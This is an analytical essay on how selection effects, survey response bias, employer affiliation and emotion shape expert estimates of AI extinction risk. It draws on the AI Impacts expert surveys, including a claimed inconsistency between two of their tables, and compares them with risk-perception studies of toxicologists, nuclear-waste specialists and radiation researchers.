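Filtering makes agreement among informed people less useful as evidence. Suppose each of the four steps convinces 80% of the people who hear it if the claim is true and 70% if it is false. Then 80% of the people who have heard everything will believe a true claim and 70% will believe a false one. Learning that one of them believes the claim favors its truth by only 1.14 to 1. If everyone had to hear all four steps, 41% would believe a true claim and 24% a false one, so the agreement of a person picked at random would favor its truth by 1.7 to 1. These numbers are invented, and a longer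 chain of steps would make the difference larger.

Learning that most AI safety researchers are worried should therefore raise someone's estimate of the risk by less than if those researchers were a random sample of people who had done the same reading, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate. Filtering also doesn't show whether any step of an argument is wrong, or which one. People can still find that out by examining the steps.

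People who stopped listening are also a biased group. In the example where an argument deserved 10%, those who read on had overrated it at 15%, and those who gave up had underrated it at 5%. On Trammell's assumptions, people who drop a subject have on average underrated the argument that put them off. Discarding the engaged researchers' 9% and keeping the less engaged researchers' 5% would therefore still leave a biased sample.

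Selection can affect expert skeptics too. In an online discussion of a forecasting tournament, one commenter suggested that only people who already thought AI fairly dangerous became safety researchers. Another replied that forecasters who took the danger seriously might have left forecasting to work on it, leaving unusually skeptical forecasters behind. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* makes a similar case about philosophy. Many students see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers may avoid it. If so, the low share of theists among philosophers overall is no more neutral as evidence than the high share among specialists in philosophy of religion.

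Selection can shift the average estimate both in the field people join and in the profession they leave, but not necessarily by the same amount. Imagine 1,000 forecasters, 100 of whom put a risk at 20% and 900 at 2%, for an average of 3.8%. If 30 of the worried forecasters leave to work on the risk, the average among those who remain falls only to 3.3%. The 30 who left average 20%, and they could make up much of the field they join if it is small. A small field that people enter because of their beliefs will usually be less representative than the large profession they came from.

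Another reply to Trammell and Sempere is that if strong objections existed, somebody would have learned the arguments well enough to raise those objections. Raemon, a LessWrong user, described reading critics of the case for AI risk for four years and finding that they did not seem to understand or answer its main points, which made Raemon more confident in the case. Raemon had since found some critics who addressed most of the main points, but none whose objections showed that the risk was small. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought it could only be weak evidence when selection is so strong. Most people who have not studied an unusual idea will object to it badly whether it is right or wrong. Bad objections from well-informed critics are much better evidence, but there are fewer such critics.

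Good critics also need a reason to look for flaws. *Show Outside Critics* recommends finding capable people who have such an incentive, as the Vatican did with its devil's advocates and journals do with referees, and criticizes people who talk a lot about overcoming bias for doing this no more than anyone else. AI companies would benefit from a convincing argument that their products cannot cause a catastrophe, and they can afford to pay for one. The lack of such an argument is therefore more telling than it would be for a claim that didn't threaten anyone's profits. It would be more telling still if the companies had tried hard to find one, but for much of the time people have been arguing about AI risk, it was easier to ignore the subject.

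## Surveys of AI researchers

The figures of 9% and 5% come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition is the main evidence that AI researchers who have thought more about the subject give higher risk estimates. But two of its published tables contradict each other about how these researchers differ from those who have thought less about it, and the gap is probably smaller than the medians suggest.

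Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They wrote to the 18,459 people for whom they had working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). They asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." Later in the survey, each respondent got one of three versions of a question about human extinction.

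### Who counts as engaged

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the survey's methods, gives the full wording of the question about engagement. "Very little" meant that respondents could not remember thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. "A little" meant that the topic had come up in conversation a few times, and "a moderate amount" meant that they read about it now and again. "A lot" meant that they had thought about it enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" meant that they had a particular interest in it.

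The engaged group combines the top two answers, and the less engaged group the bottom two. On the question about long-run effects, the engaged group had 1,113 members and the less engaged group had 621. About 280 people, or 10.3% of respondents, chose "a great deal." So roughly three-quarters of the engaged group had thought about the subject enough to have an opinion but did not call it a particular interest. If people with a particular interest gave very different estimates, the engaged group's combined results might not show it.

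Long experience in AI is different from thinking about its risks, and is associated with slightly lower estimates. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 48% of those who had spent at least 20 years in their current field. Perhaps people learn over time that AI is less dangerous than it looks, or perhaps researchers who started decades ago were always less worried than those who joined later.

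### Two tables that contradict each other

Grace and colleagues reported the answers about long-run effects in two ways. One table gives the percentage of each group who put an outcome's probability above 10%, and another gives each group's median. Side by side, the results are:

| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave over 10% to an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
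| Gave over 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must be above 10%, not 5%. The results for extremely good outcomes are also impossible, because a group in which 41% answered above 10% cannot have a median of 15%, and one in which 68% did cannot have a median of 10%. The tables also conflict on which group was more optimistic.

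Both tables appear in the January 2024 preprint and, unchanged, in the October 2025 journal version. Grace's FAQ does not mention the conflict. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines a separate problem, how to turn the survey's answers into forecasts of when AI will reach milestones.

The 71% figure is probably wrong. Grace and colleagues report that 2,704 people answered this question and that 38% of them, or about 1,020, gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If 71% of the 1,113 engaged respondents and 34% of the 621 less engaged ones did so, those two groups account for about 1,000 of the 1,020. That leaves only about 20 (2%) among the other 970 respondents, most of whom had presumably thought about the subject a moderate amount. A rate that low is hard to believe when the rate was 34% among those who had thought less and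 71% among those who had thought more.

The simplest explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped. In that case, 71% of the engaged group gave an extremely good outcome a greater than 10% chance, and 41% gave an extremely bad outcome a greater than 10% chance. All four percentages would then fit the medians, as long as "greater than 10%" means "at least 10%." Grace and colleagues use the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere. About 37% of the remaining respondents would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which also fits because it falls between the 34% and the 41%. This is only a reconstruction, but anyone can check it against the anonymized answers, which are public.

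If it is right, 41% of engaged researchers and 34% of less engaged ones gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That difference is much smaller than the published one, but still unlikely to be due to chance. For an extremely good outcome, the figures would be 71% and 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median for an extremely good outcome was also higher in the engaged group. So engaged researchers may expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad, without being more pessimistic overall. People who expect AI to transform the world have a reason to think about it whether they are worried or excited.

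### A difference of a few percentage points

The medians of 9% and 5% come from the extinction questions, so the error in the tables does not affect them. But they can still mislead because people tend to answer in round numbers.

On the most general version of the extinction question, the median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. Since at least half must have answered 5% or less, at most about 3% can have chosen a number between 5% and 10%. Another version asked specifically about humans being unable to control AI. Its median was twice as high, at 10%, although the share answering 10% or more was only four percentage points larger, at 51%.

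The engagement gap may look large for the same reason. If the engaged group's median was 9%, at most half of that group answered 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question, about 47% of all respondents did. Since the engaged group made up about 41% of respondents, at least 44% of everyone else must also have answered 10% or more. The share giving such an answer was therefore at most six percentage points higher in the engaged group than among everyone else.

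"Everyone else" includes people who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought, so the difference between the most and least engaged could be larger. Like the medians, the measure does not reflect how high the high answers were.

Still, the whole six-point gap could come from a weak tendency for worried researchers to study the risk, or from a weak effect of study on their estimates. Suppose study changed nobody's estimate. The gap would exist if 44% of researchers with high estimates had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 39% of those with low estimates. Suppose instead that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject started with the same estimates as the rest. The gap would exist if study had moved six in every hundred of them from below 10% to 10% or more.

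In another study, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of improbable events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. A critic of the survey might conclude that researchers who say 5% would say far less if they thought harder. Grace, of AI Impacts, replies that people who have thought more about the subject should then give lower estimates, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. However, these researchers may have started with higher estimates than their colleagues and lowered them as they learned more.

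### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field emailed 1,090 people in 2024 or 2025, and about 10% responded. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea of instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

The correlation is weak. Its square is 0.05, so differences in familiarity with instrumental convergence are associated with only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The sample is also small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to almost zero. Field compared several concepts with several beliefs, and only some of the pairs showed a significant relationship.

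Some of the other differences look larger. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

All of these results are harder to interpret because of how Field found the safety researchers. Most people on the mailing list had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, where Field was doing the study. Every average Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, for example), so the averages probably come from just seven people.

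Seven people can have a large effect on a correlation in a sample of 111. Their average answer on whether the risks are overstated was 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers are) below the overall average. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations above average in their familiarity with instrumental convergence, which is a guess, they alone would produce a correlation of around −0.15, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

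The safety researchers also disagreed with the others about how close advanced AI is. Field asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Asked whether current methods can produce it, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for industry staff. They were also much less inclined to say it is too far away to be worth worrying about. So someone may think the risks are overstated because they expect the technology to arrive late or never, even if they have no view on whether it would be safe.

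Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity. People usually come across a term like "instrumental convergence" only after reading a fair amount about AI risk, and someone who found the opening arguments weak would probably have stopped before then. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, which changed their opinions only slightly, if at all.

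### Surveys of people who work on safety

A researcher who wants the views of engaged people could survey only those who work on AI safety. Their jobs show that they are engaged, so the survey doesn't need self-ratings of engagement. But few people spend their careers trying to prevent a disaster they consider impossible, so such a survey selects its respondents partly by their concern. Field's safety fellowship is a small example, since people who think AI risk is nonsense are unlikely to apply.

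Even a 100% response rate would not solve this problem, because the survey would still miss people who had stopped studying the subject or left the field.

These surveys are more useful for studying disagreement among specialists. Suppose everyone in a sample had read the same literature, and their estimates ranged from 2% to 90%. Worried people choosing to study the risk could explain why none of them said zero, but something else would have to explain why their estimates differed so much.

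Surveying a broader group of researchers avoids selecting people by their jobs, but even a large sample can be unrepresentative. AI Impacts compares its survey, which had a response rate of 15%, with one that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of only 4%. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues did not explain clearly how they chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a lower response rate does leave more room for response bias.

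### How much response bias could matter

A survey's response rate alone does little to narrow down the share of invited researchers who are concerned about AI. Suppose that 15% of those invited respond and that 40% of respondents are concerned, meaning that they give at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents were concerned by this definition, depending on the question. Concerned respondents would then make up 6% of everyone invited, so the share of all invitees who are concerned could be anywhere from 6%, if no nonrespondents are concerned, to 91%, if all of them are.

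A narrower range requires an assumption about how much concern affects people's willingness to answer. Let q be the share of respondents who are concerned, and suppose that concerned people are r times as likely to answer as unconcerned people. The share of concerned people in the whole population is then

p = q / (q + r(1 − q))

If q is 40%, the results are:

| Concerned people's likelihood of answering, relative to others | Concerned share of the population |
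|---|---|
| Half as likely | 57% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Three times as likely | 18% |

A hypothetical group of 1,100 researchers, 200 of whom are concerned, shows where the 18% comes from. If 30% of the concerned researchers and 10% of the other 900 answer the survey, 60 of the 150 respondents are concerned. That is 40%, more than twice the true figure. The overall response rate is 14%, close to the real one, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

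### What the checks can detect

People are more likely to answer a survey if they care about its subject, so Grace and colleagues offered payment to attract less interested people and kept the subject vague in the invitation. They first tested a $50 payment on a small group, and offered it to everyone after it substantially raised the response rate. The invitation described the survey only as being about "the future of AI progress," but it linked to past surveys and named some of the organizers, so recipients could have found out more.

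Few people seem to have quit after learning what the questions were about. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. AI Impacts calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%.

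Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. Women, people in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to answer, as were people in Asia, though only slightly. Respondents who had gone to college in Asia gave a median 10% chance of extinction, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so a more representative sample might have been slightly more worried. But public records don't show what people think about AI risk, so this comparison could not detect even a large difference in response rates between concerned and unconcerned researchers with the same careers.

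The best argument that response bias did not create the 5% median is that, as AI Impacts points out, the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject. They are unlikely to have answered because of strong feelings about AI risk.

That argument does not rule out response bias in the 9% figure, because it does not apply to engaged researchers, whose concern is the most likely to affect whether they answer. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and recalls that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation. It thinks the effect on the overall results is small, because there are few such researchers.

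A response bias too weak to change the survey's main result much could still explain the whole gap between engaged researchers and everyone else. At most half of the engaged group gave extinction a 10% chance or more, against at least 44% of everyone else. If engaged researchers with high estimates were 1.25 times as likely to answer as those with low ones, and concern had no effect on whether anyone else answered, the true figure for engaged researchers would be about 44%, and there would be no gap by this measure.

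There is no direct evidence that the bias was this strong, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, which got answers from 20% of the researchers it contacted at two of the same conferences. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than in any edition of Grace's survey. Response bias could explain why a survey with a higher response rate found less concern. But AI Impacts notes that the 2016 edition of Grace's survey also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 edition, and the median was 5% in both.

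In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who did not want to take the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned consequences they hoped to prevent, such as campaigns to slow down AI. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this motive is. A better test, suggested by AI Impacts, would be to offer some researchers much more than $50. If a random group offered $500 had a much higher response rate but gave the same estimates, both overall and among its engaged members, response bias would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

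### Why a bigger survey would not settle the question

The 2023 survey could not have separated learning from selection, even if every researcher had answered and all the published tables were correct. Adjusting for age, country and employer would not help much, because people alike in all three ways may have had very different levels of worry when they started.

The survey could have asked respondents what they used to think, as De Cruz asked philosophers of religion about their past beliefs. Someone who once rejected belief in God will probably remember it, but will find it much harder to remember whether they would have said 5% or 9% six years ago. People who have changed their minds may also underestimate how much their views changed.

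Repeat surveys provide a little more evidence. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. By the 2023 survey, ChatGPT had appeared and two widely publicized open letters had warned about AI, so researchers had presumably heard much more about the risks. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Yet between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, and average answers to the extinction questions hardly changed.

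The fall in the average estimate between the 2022 and 2023 surveys counts somewhat against the idea that merely hearing more about AI risk makes researchers give much higher estimates. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences, while the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the others, so the added venues probably don't explain the fall. But the people publishing at a conference also change from year to year. If newcomers were less worried than the people they joined, the average could stay the same or fall even while individual researchers became more worried. Checking this would require surveying the same researchers again.

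## Employers, professions and feelings in specialists' judgments

AI researchers who have thought a lot about the dangers of AI give extinction a somewhat higher probability than those who have not. In older fields, people who study a hazard have usually worried less about it than others do. Toxicologists, for example, tend to worry less about chemicals than the public does, and scientists less about nuclear waste.

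In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues compared 150 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology with 1,506 members of the Canadian public in the early 1990s. For 36 of 38 hazards, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to call the hazard a "high risk".

An earlier American study points to one reason. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic questioned 170 toxicologists and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. (The full results came out in 1992, with Neil publishing as Kraus.) Toxicologists know that any substance can be poisonous in a large enough dose and that a small dose of a poison may do no harm. Many laypeople seemed to think of a chemical as either safe or dangerous. Fewer than half of the Portland residents recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical will probably not give a person cancer.

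This looks like a learning effect, since someone who understands doses has good reason to be less afraid of traces of a chemical in food. But people who distrust chemicals may also avoid careers in toxicology, and neither study began following toxicologists before their training.

Survey results on the risks of nuclear waste depend heavily on which engaged people are included. For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report funded by a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed five groups in Colorado and New Mexico. The table gives the share of each group who saw "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk" in storing nuclear waste permanently.

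| Group | Saw extreme risk or a lot of risk |
|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organization | 69% |
| General public | 56% |
| Members of business associations | 35% |
| State legislators | 27% |
| Scientists | 25% |

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues chose the four smaller groups because their members tend to be better informed about nuclear waste policy, and more involved in it, than the average citizen. Three of these groups were less worried than the public and one was more so. Engagement would therefore appear to go with low estimates of the risk if it were measured by membership in a scientific society, but with high estimates if it were measured by membership in the Sierra Club.

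The scientists came from fields including physics, geology and medicine, so many of them were not nuclear specialists. Business people were almost as calm, although they were not selected for their knowledge of science. The gap between the public and business people was 21 percentage points, compared with 31 between the public and the scientists. Something that scientists share with business people, such as income or politics, could therefore explain much of the difference.

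In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from laypeople. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones compared groups that also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to correlate with risk judgments.

Sex can explain part of the gap between toxicologists and the public. About 77% of the Canadian toxicologists were men, and the women among them tended to rate hazards as riskier than the men did. If 30% of men and 50% of women called a hazard a high risk, whether or not they were toxicologists, then 35% of a group that is 77% male would call it a high risk, compared with 40% of a group that is half male. That 5-point gap would come entirely from the share of men in each group. Many of the real gaps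 were larger, but specialists also differ from the public in education, income and age, which may explain some of the remainder.

Rowe and Wright found just as little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople. Wright, Bolger and Rowe write in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* that only one earlier study had checked both groups' estimates against the true number of deaths from various causes. The experts came closer, but there were only 15 of them, from various fields. So the calm of nuclear and chemical specialists is weak evidence that studying a risk makes people's estimates more accurate, and it can't show whether AI researchers should be calmer too.

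### Experience can go with less worry or more

Comparing specialists with each other avoids some of these problems, because they have more in common. In *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea*, Seong, Kwon and colleagues (2017) asked 120 people at a scientific meeting how far they agreed that a dose of several microsieverts, which is within the range of natural background radiation, might harm their health. On a scale from 1 to 7, researchers with less than a year's experience averaged 3.76, and those with at least 11 years averaged 1.60. The difference remained when Seong and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, seniority and how often people worked with radiation.

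Only 20 people had 11 years' experience or more, and worry did not fall steadily across the less experienced groups. Average worry was 3.00 among people with one to three years' experience, 3.32 at four to five years and 2.94 at six to ten. Seong and colleagues take their results to mean that continuing education affects how people see the risk. But the most experienced researchers are also the ones who stayed, and more worried people may have left.

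Suppose that newcomers always average 3.76, nobody ever changes their mind, and the people who leave the field average 5. If 64% of newcomers left, those who remained would average 1.60. That share is large but conceivable, because more than half of the respondents were master's students or researchers with only a master's degree, and many of them may not make a career of radiation research. Exit could explain part of the drop, but worried people would have to be far more likely to leave than calm ones for it to explain all of it.

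In *Pregnancy Care in Times of Cannabis Legalization*, Wollscheid, Burke and colleagues (2025) asked 143 German midwives to rate how much they knew about cannabis use in pregnancy and how dangerous they thought it was. Midwives who said they knew more saw more risk, but the correlations were weak, at 0.20 for risk to the fetus and 0.26 for risk to the pregnant woman. Older midwives reported more knowledge and saw more danger. After the researchers adjusted for age, the link between knowledge and perceived risk to the woman remained, but the link for risk to the fetus could easily have been due to chance. The survey also included 141 doctors, who saw about as much risk as the midwives, but the researchers looked for a link with knowledge only among the midwives.

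Selection could play a part here too, since a midwife who worries about cannabis has more reason to read about it. But if study did change people's minds in both professions, it may have changed them in opposite directions because they learned different things. Radiation researchers learn that everyone receives small doses all the time, while midwives learn that the main active ingredient of cannabis crosses the placenta, although the evidence of lasting harm is inconclusive.

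Experts can worry more than an industry's workers and managers about one risk, but less than its managers about another. Song and Zhang (2022), in *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry*, surveyed 220 miners and 86 managers at two Chinese lead and zinc mines, along with 96 outside experts. They expected the experts to see the least risk, but the experts were the most worried about occupational diseases, with an average rating of 4.14, compared with 3.90 for miners and 3.88 for managers. On accidents, the experts' average of 3.71 fell between the managers' 3.88 and the miners' 3.55.

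### Toxicologists and their employers

Specialists who have studied the same hazard for the same length of time may disagree depending on where they work. Both surveys of toxicologists asked whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. The Canadian survey also asked whether, in general, an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed.

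| Employer | Animal reactions predict human ones (Canada) | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (Canada) | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 68% | 42% | 22% |
| Universities | 72% | 58% | 49% |
| Government | 68% | 56% | 53% |

Canadian toxicologists trusted animal tests about equally wherever they worked, but when the question mentioned a finding of cancer, trust fell by 26 points in industry and by 12 or 13 points elsewhere. In the American survey, industry toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than others in animal tests generally, but less when a test had found cancer. Among Canadians outside the profession, trust rose when a test had found cancer, from 60% for animal reactions in general to 82%.

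Slovic and colleagues had only 37 to 60 Canadian toxicologists in each category of employer, so chance could have produced the difference between employers in Canada. But the American survey had already found a larger difference in the same direction, which makes the Canadian one more convincing.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, found a similar pattern for nuclear waste among 1,011 scientists and engineers, apparently the same ones Jenkins-Smith and colleagues had surveyed. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organizations or private research laboratories, or as business consultants. Life scientists also saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers. The difference between employers remained when the comparison accounted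 for field, so it did not arise just because biologists tend to work in universities. All these differences were statistically significant, but even a modest difference can be significant in a sample of 1,011.

Government toxicologists were about as worried as academics, while scientists in federal organizations were among the least worried about nuclear waste. An employer's connection with the hazard may matter more than whether the employer is public or private. Many government toxicologists work for agencies that regulate chemicals, whereas Colorado and New Mexico had large federal facilities that made or used nuclear materials.

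### Why people who work together tend to agree

An affiliation effect could come about through sorting, incentives or shared information, and all three fit what toxicologists said about animal tests.

Sorting happens before anyone starts work. A toxicologist who thinks most industrial chemicals are dangerous may not apply to a chemical company, and the company may not want to hire someone with that view. If sorting explains why the industry toxicologists doubted the cancer findings, they would have doubted them just as much at a university.

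Incentives change people's views after they enter a field. Toxicologists whose employer sells a chemical have a reason to look for flaws in studies that find it harmful, but not in studies that find it safe. This can affect the conclusions of honest toxicologists too, because anyone who checks only the unwelcome studies will find more mistakes in them, even if the others contain just as many.

Two groups of honest, unbiased people can also judge a risk differently because members of each group share information that the other lacks. Slovic and colleagues found that industry toxicologists had more experience with humans and with product testing, while academics worked more with animals and cell cultures. People in industry may have seen chemicals that gave rats tumors but did workers no apparent harm, which would be evidence that academics lacked. Academics, in turn, may have known more about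 how such tumors develop.

If incentives shape industry toxicologists' estimates, that would be a reason to give the estimates less weight on questions that affect their employers, but if experience shapes them, it would make sense to ask the toxicologists what they have seen.

A researcher could test for incentives by asking industry toxicologists to assess similar studies of their own company's products and of a competitor's. If the toxicologists found more faults in the studies of their own company's products, neither a generally relaxed attitude to chemicals nor long experience of misleading animal tests would explain the difference. To test for sorting, researchers could ask students about chemical risks before taking their first jobs.

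People can disagree a good deal even when they have the same evidence. Slovic and colleagues showed the Canadian toxicologists a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people agreed with the majority of an official expert panel on all four.

### Employers and AI risk

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, academics and industry researchers both gave a median estimate of 5%. This is some evidence against a large effect of affiliation, but there could still be a smaller one. Because answers bunch at 5% and 10%, two groups could have the same median even if 38% of one and 48% of the other answered 10% or more. "Industry" also included anyone at a company who had published at the surveyed conferences, and most of these people do not work for the few companies building the most advanced systems.

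The difference that Field found between safety researchers and industry staff is much larger, but it is based on only about seven safety researchers. The two groups also have opposing career interests, so each can accuse the other of financial bias. People at an AI laboratory may have salaries and shares that depend on the company continuing to build powerful systems, while people at an organization that works to prevent AI disasters depend on donors who think such disasters are likely enough to be worth preventing.

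Both accusations could be correct, but averaging the two groups' estimates would not cancel the biases. Suppose the evidence justifies an estimate of 5%, but incentives lower the laboratory's average to 4% and raise the safety organization's to 15%. The midpoint is 9.5%, almost twice the justified estimate. When the justified estimate is close to zero, bias can raise it much further than it can lower it.

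Members of a laboratory's safety team have mixed incentives. Their employer benefits if people think its systems are safe, but their jobs exist because somebody thinks the systems might not be. Sorting may also work differently for them, since some worried people join a laboratory to make it safer while others refuse to work there. A survey that puts all laboratory staff in one category would mix the safety team with a much larger group who were never especially interested in the danger.

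### Departures from AI companies

Sorting continues after people are hired. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI. Robinson called the company's culture "broken," and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to do the same.

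A few departures can change a safety team's average estimate much more than the whole company's. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, 950 put the risk at 5%. The other 50 are the safety team, of whom 30 say 30% and 20 say 10%. Fifteen of those who say 30% then leave for an outside organization whose 15 existing staff all say 20%.

| Average estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 5.9% | 5.5% |
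| Company's safety team | 22% | 18.6% |
| Outside organization | 20% | 25% |

Before the move, the company's safety team was slightly more worried than the outside organization. Afterward it was clearly less worried, although nobody had changed their mind. Someone who surveyed both groups only after the move might think that working for an AI company makes safety researchers complacent.

The real departures may not have been this selective. Coxon and Robinson both criticized their employers' conduct, which a person can do without estimating the risk as high. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might resign because they think the company is reckless, while someone who puts it at 30% might stay because they think they can do more good inside. Evan Hubinger was still a senior researcher at Anthropic when he put the risk above 10%.

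Bengio's appeal could also affect who joins these companies. If worried graduates don't apply, new employees will be less worried as a group than they would have been, and a survey that counted only resignations would miss the change.

### The affect heuristic

Specialists' own feelings can influence their judgment, as employers and colleagues do. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) suggests that people often judge how dangerous something is from their overall impression of whether it is good or bad, instead of working out the danger. They judge things they like to be useful and safe, and things they dislike to be useless and dangerous.

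The idea explains why people tend to see riskier things as less useful, even though riskier things probably tend to be more useful. People ban or abandon things that are both dangerous and useless, so the risky things that remain are usually ones with some benefit. But people see vaccines and X-rays as very useful and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse.

The two ratings might also move in opposite directions because people subtract the benefits when asked about risk and subtract the risks when asked about benefits. That would take careful thought. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would do less of this arithmetic and rely more on their feelings, so a stronger inverse relationship under time pressure would suggest that feelings were responsible.

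They randomly assigned 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities either at their own pace or within 5.2 seconds per rating. For each item, they checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. The correlation was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For nuclear power plants, it went from −0.07 to −0.30, and for alcoholic drinks from 0.07 to −0.71.

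The evidence was weaker when the researchers analyzed each student separately. The average correlation across the items each student had rated went from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The experiment supports the idea that people in a hurry rely more on their feelings, but it had too few students to show precisely how much more.

In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave people information intended to make a technology seem more or less appealing. *Affect, Reason, and Decision Making* (Slovic, 2009), the record of the data, lists nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives among the technologies. The information changed people's judgments of both risk and benefit. So someone who learns that nuclear power is more useful than they thought may also come to think it safer, even though its usefulness doesn't affect how likely a reactor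 is to leak.

In the same way, reading about diseases that AI might cure could lower a researcher's estimate of the risk of extinction, and reading about AI-generated child abuse material could raise it, even if neither subject has much bearing on how likely extinction is.

The students rated risks to Australian society on a seven-point scale rather than giving probabilities. They were also not experts, and they had five seconds to answer, unlike an expert who has thought about a question for years. But a 16-minute survey like the one by Grace and colleagues may not give experts much time to use what they know.

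### Do experts' feelings affect their judgments?

*Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* argues that emotions and values influence scientists' judgments of risk as well as the public's, especially when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Predictions of human extinction are surely at those limits, since nobody has data on how often new technologies cause it.

The Canadian toxicologists provide some evidence, since those who saw a high risk in one hazard tended to see high risks in others, even when the hazards had little in common. Ratings of nuclear power and street drugs, for example, had a correlation of 0.32. Slovic and colleagues averaged each person's ratings of all 38 hazards to measure a general tendency to see risk, then compared it with the person's judgments about the unnamed chemical. Toxicologists who saw more risk in general were less willing to accept one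 part per billion of the chemical in indoor air (a correlation of −0.24) and more likely to consider it a cause of cancer in humans (0.19).

The toxicologists did not know the chemical's name, so feelings about a notorious substance such as asbestos cannot explain these differences. They had all seen the same test results, yet their answers about a tiny exposure partly reflected how dangerous they thought the world was in general. That general view accounted for only about 6% of the variation in whether they accepted the exposure.

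The ratings don't measure feelings directly. A toxicologist might rate many risks as high because of an anxious temperament or political values, or because years of work have taught them that tests often miss dangers. The results show that specialists bring a general attitude to risk to technical questions, but not where that attitude comes from or whether it makes their answers worse.

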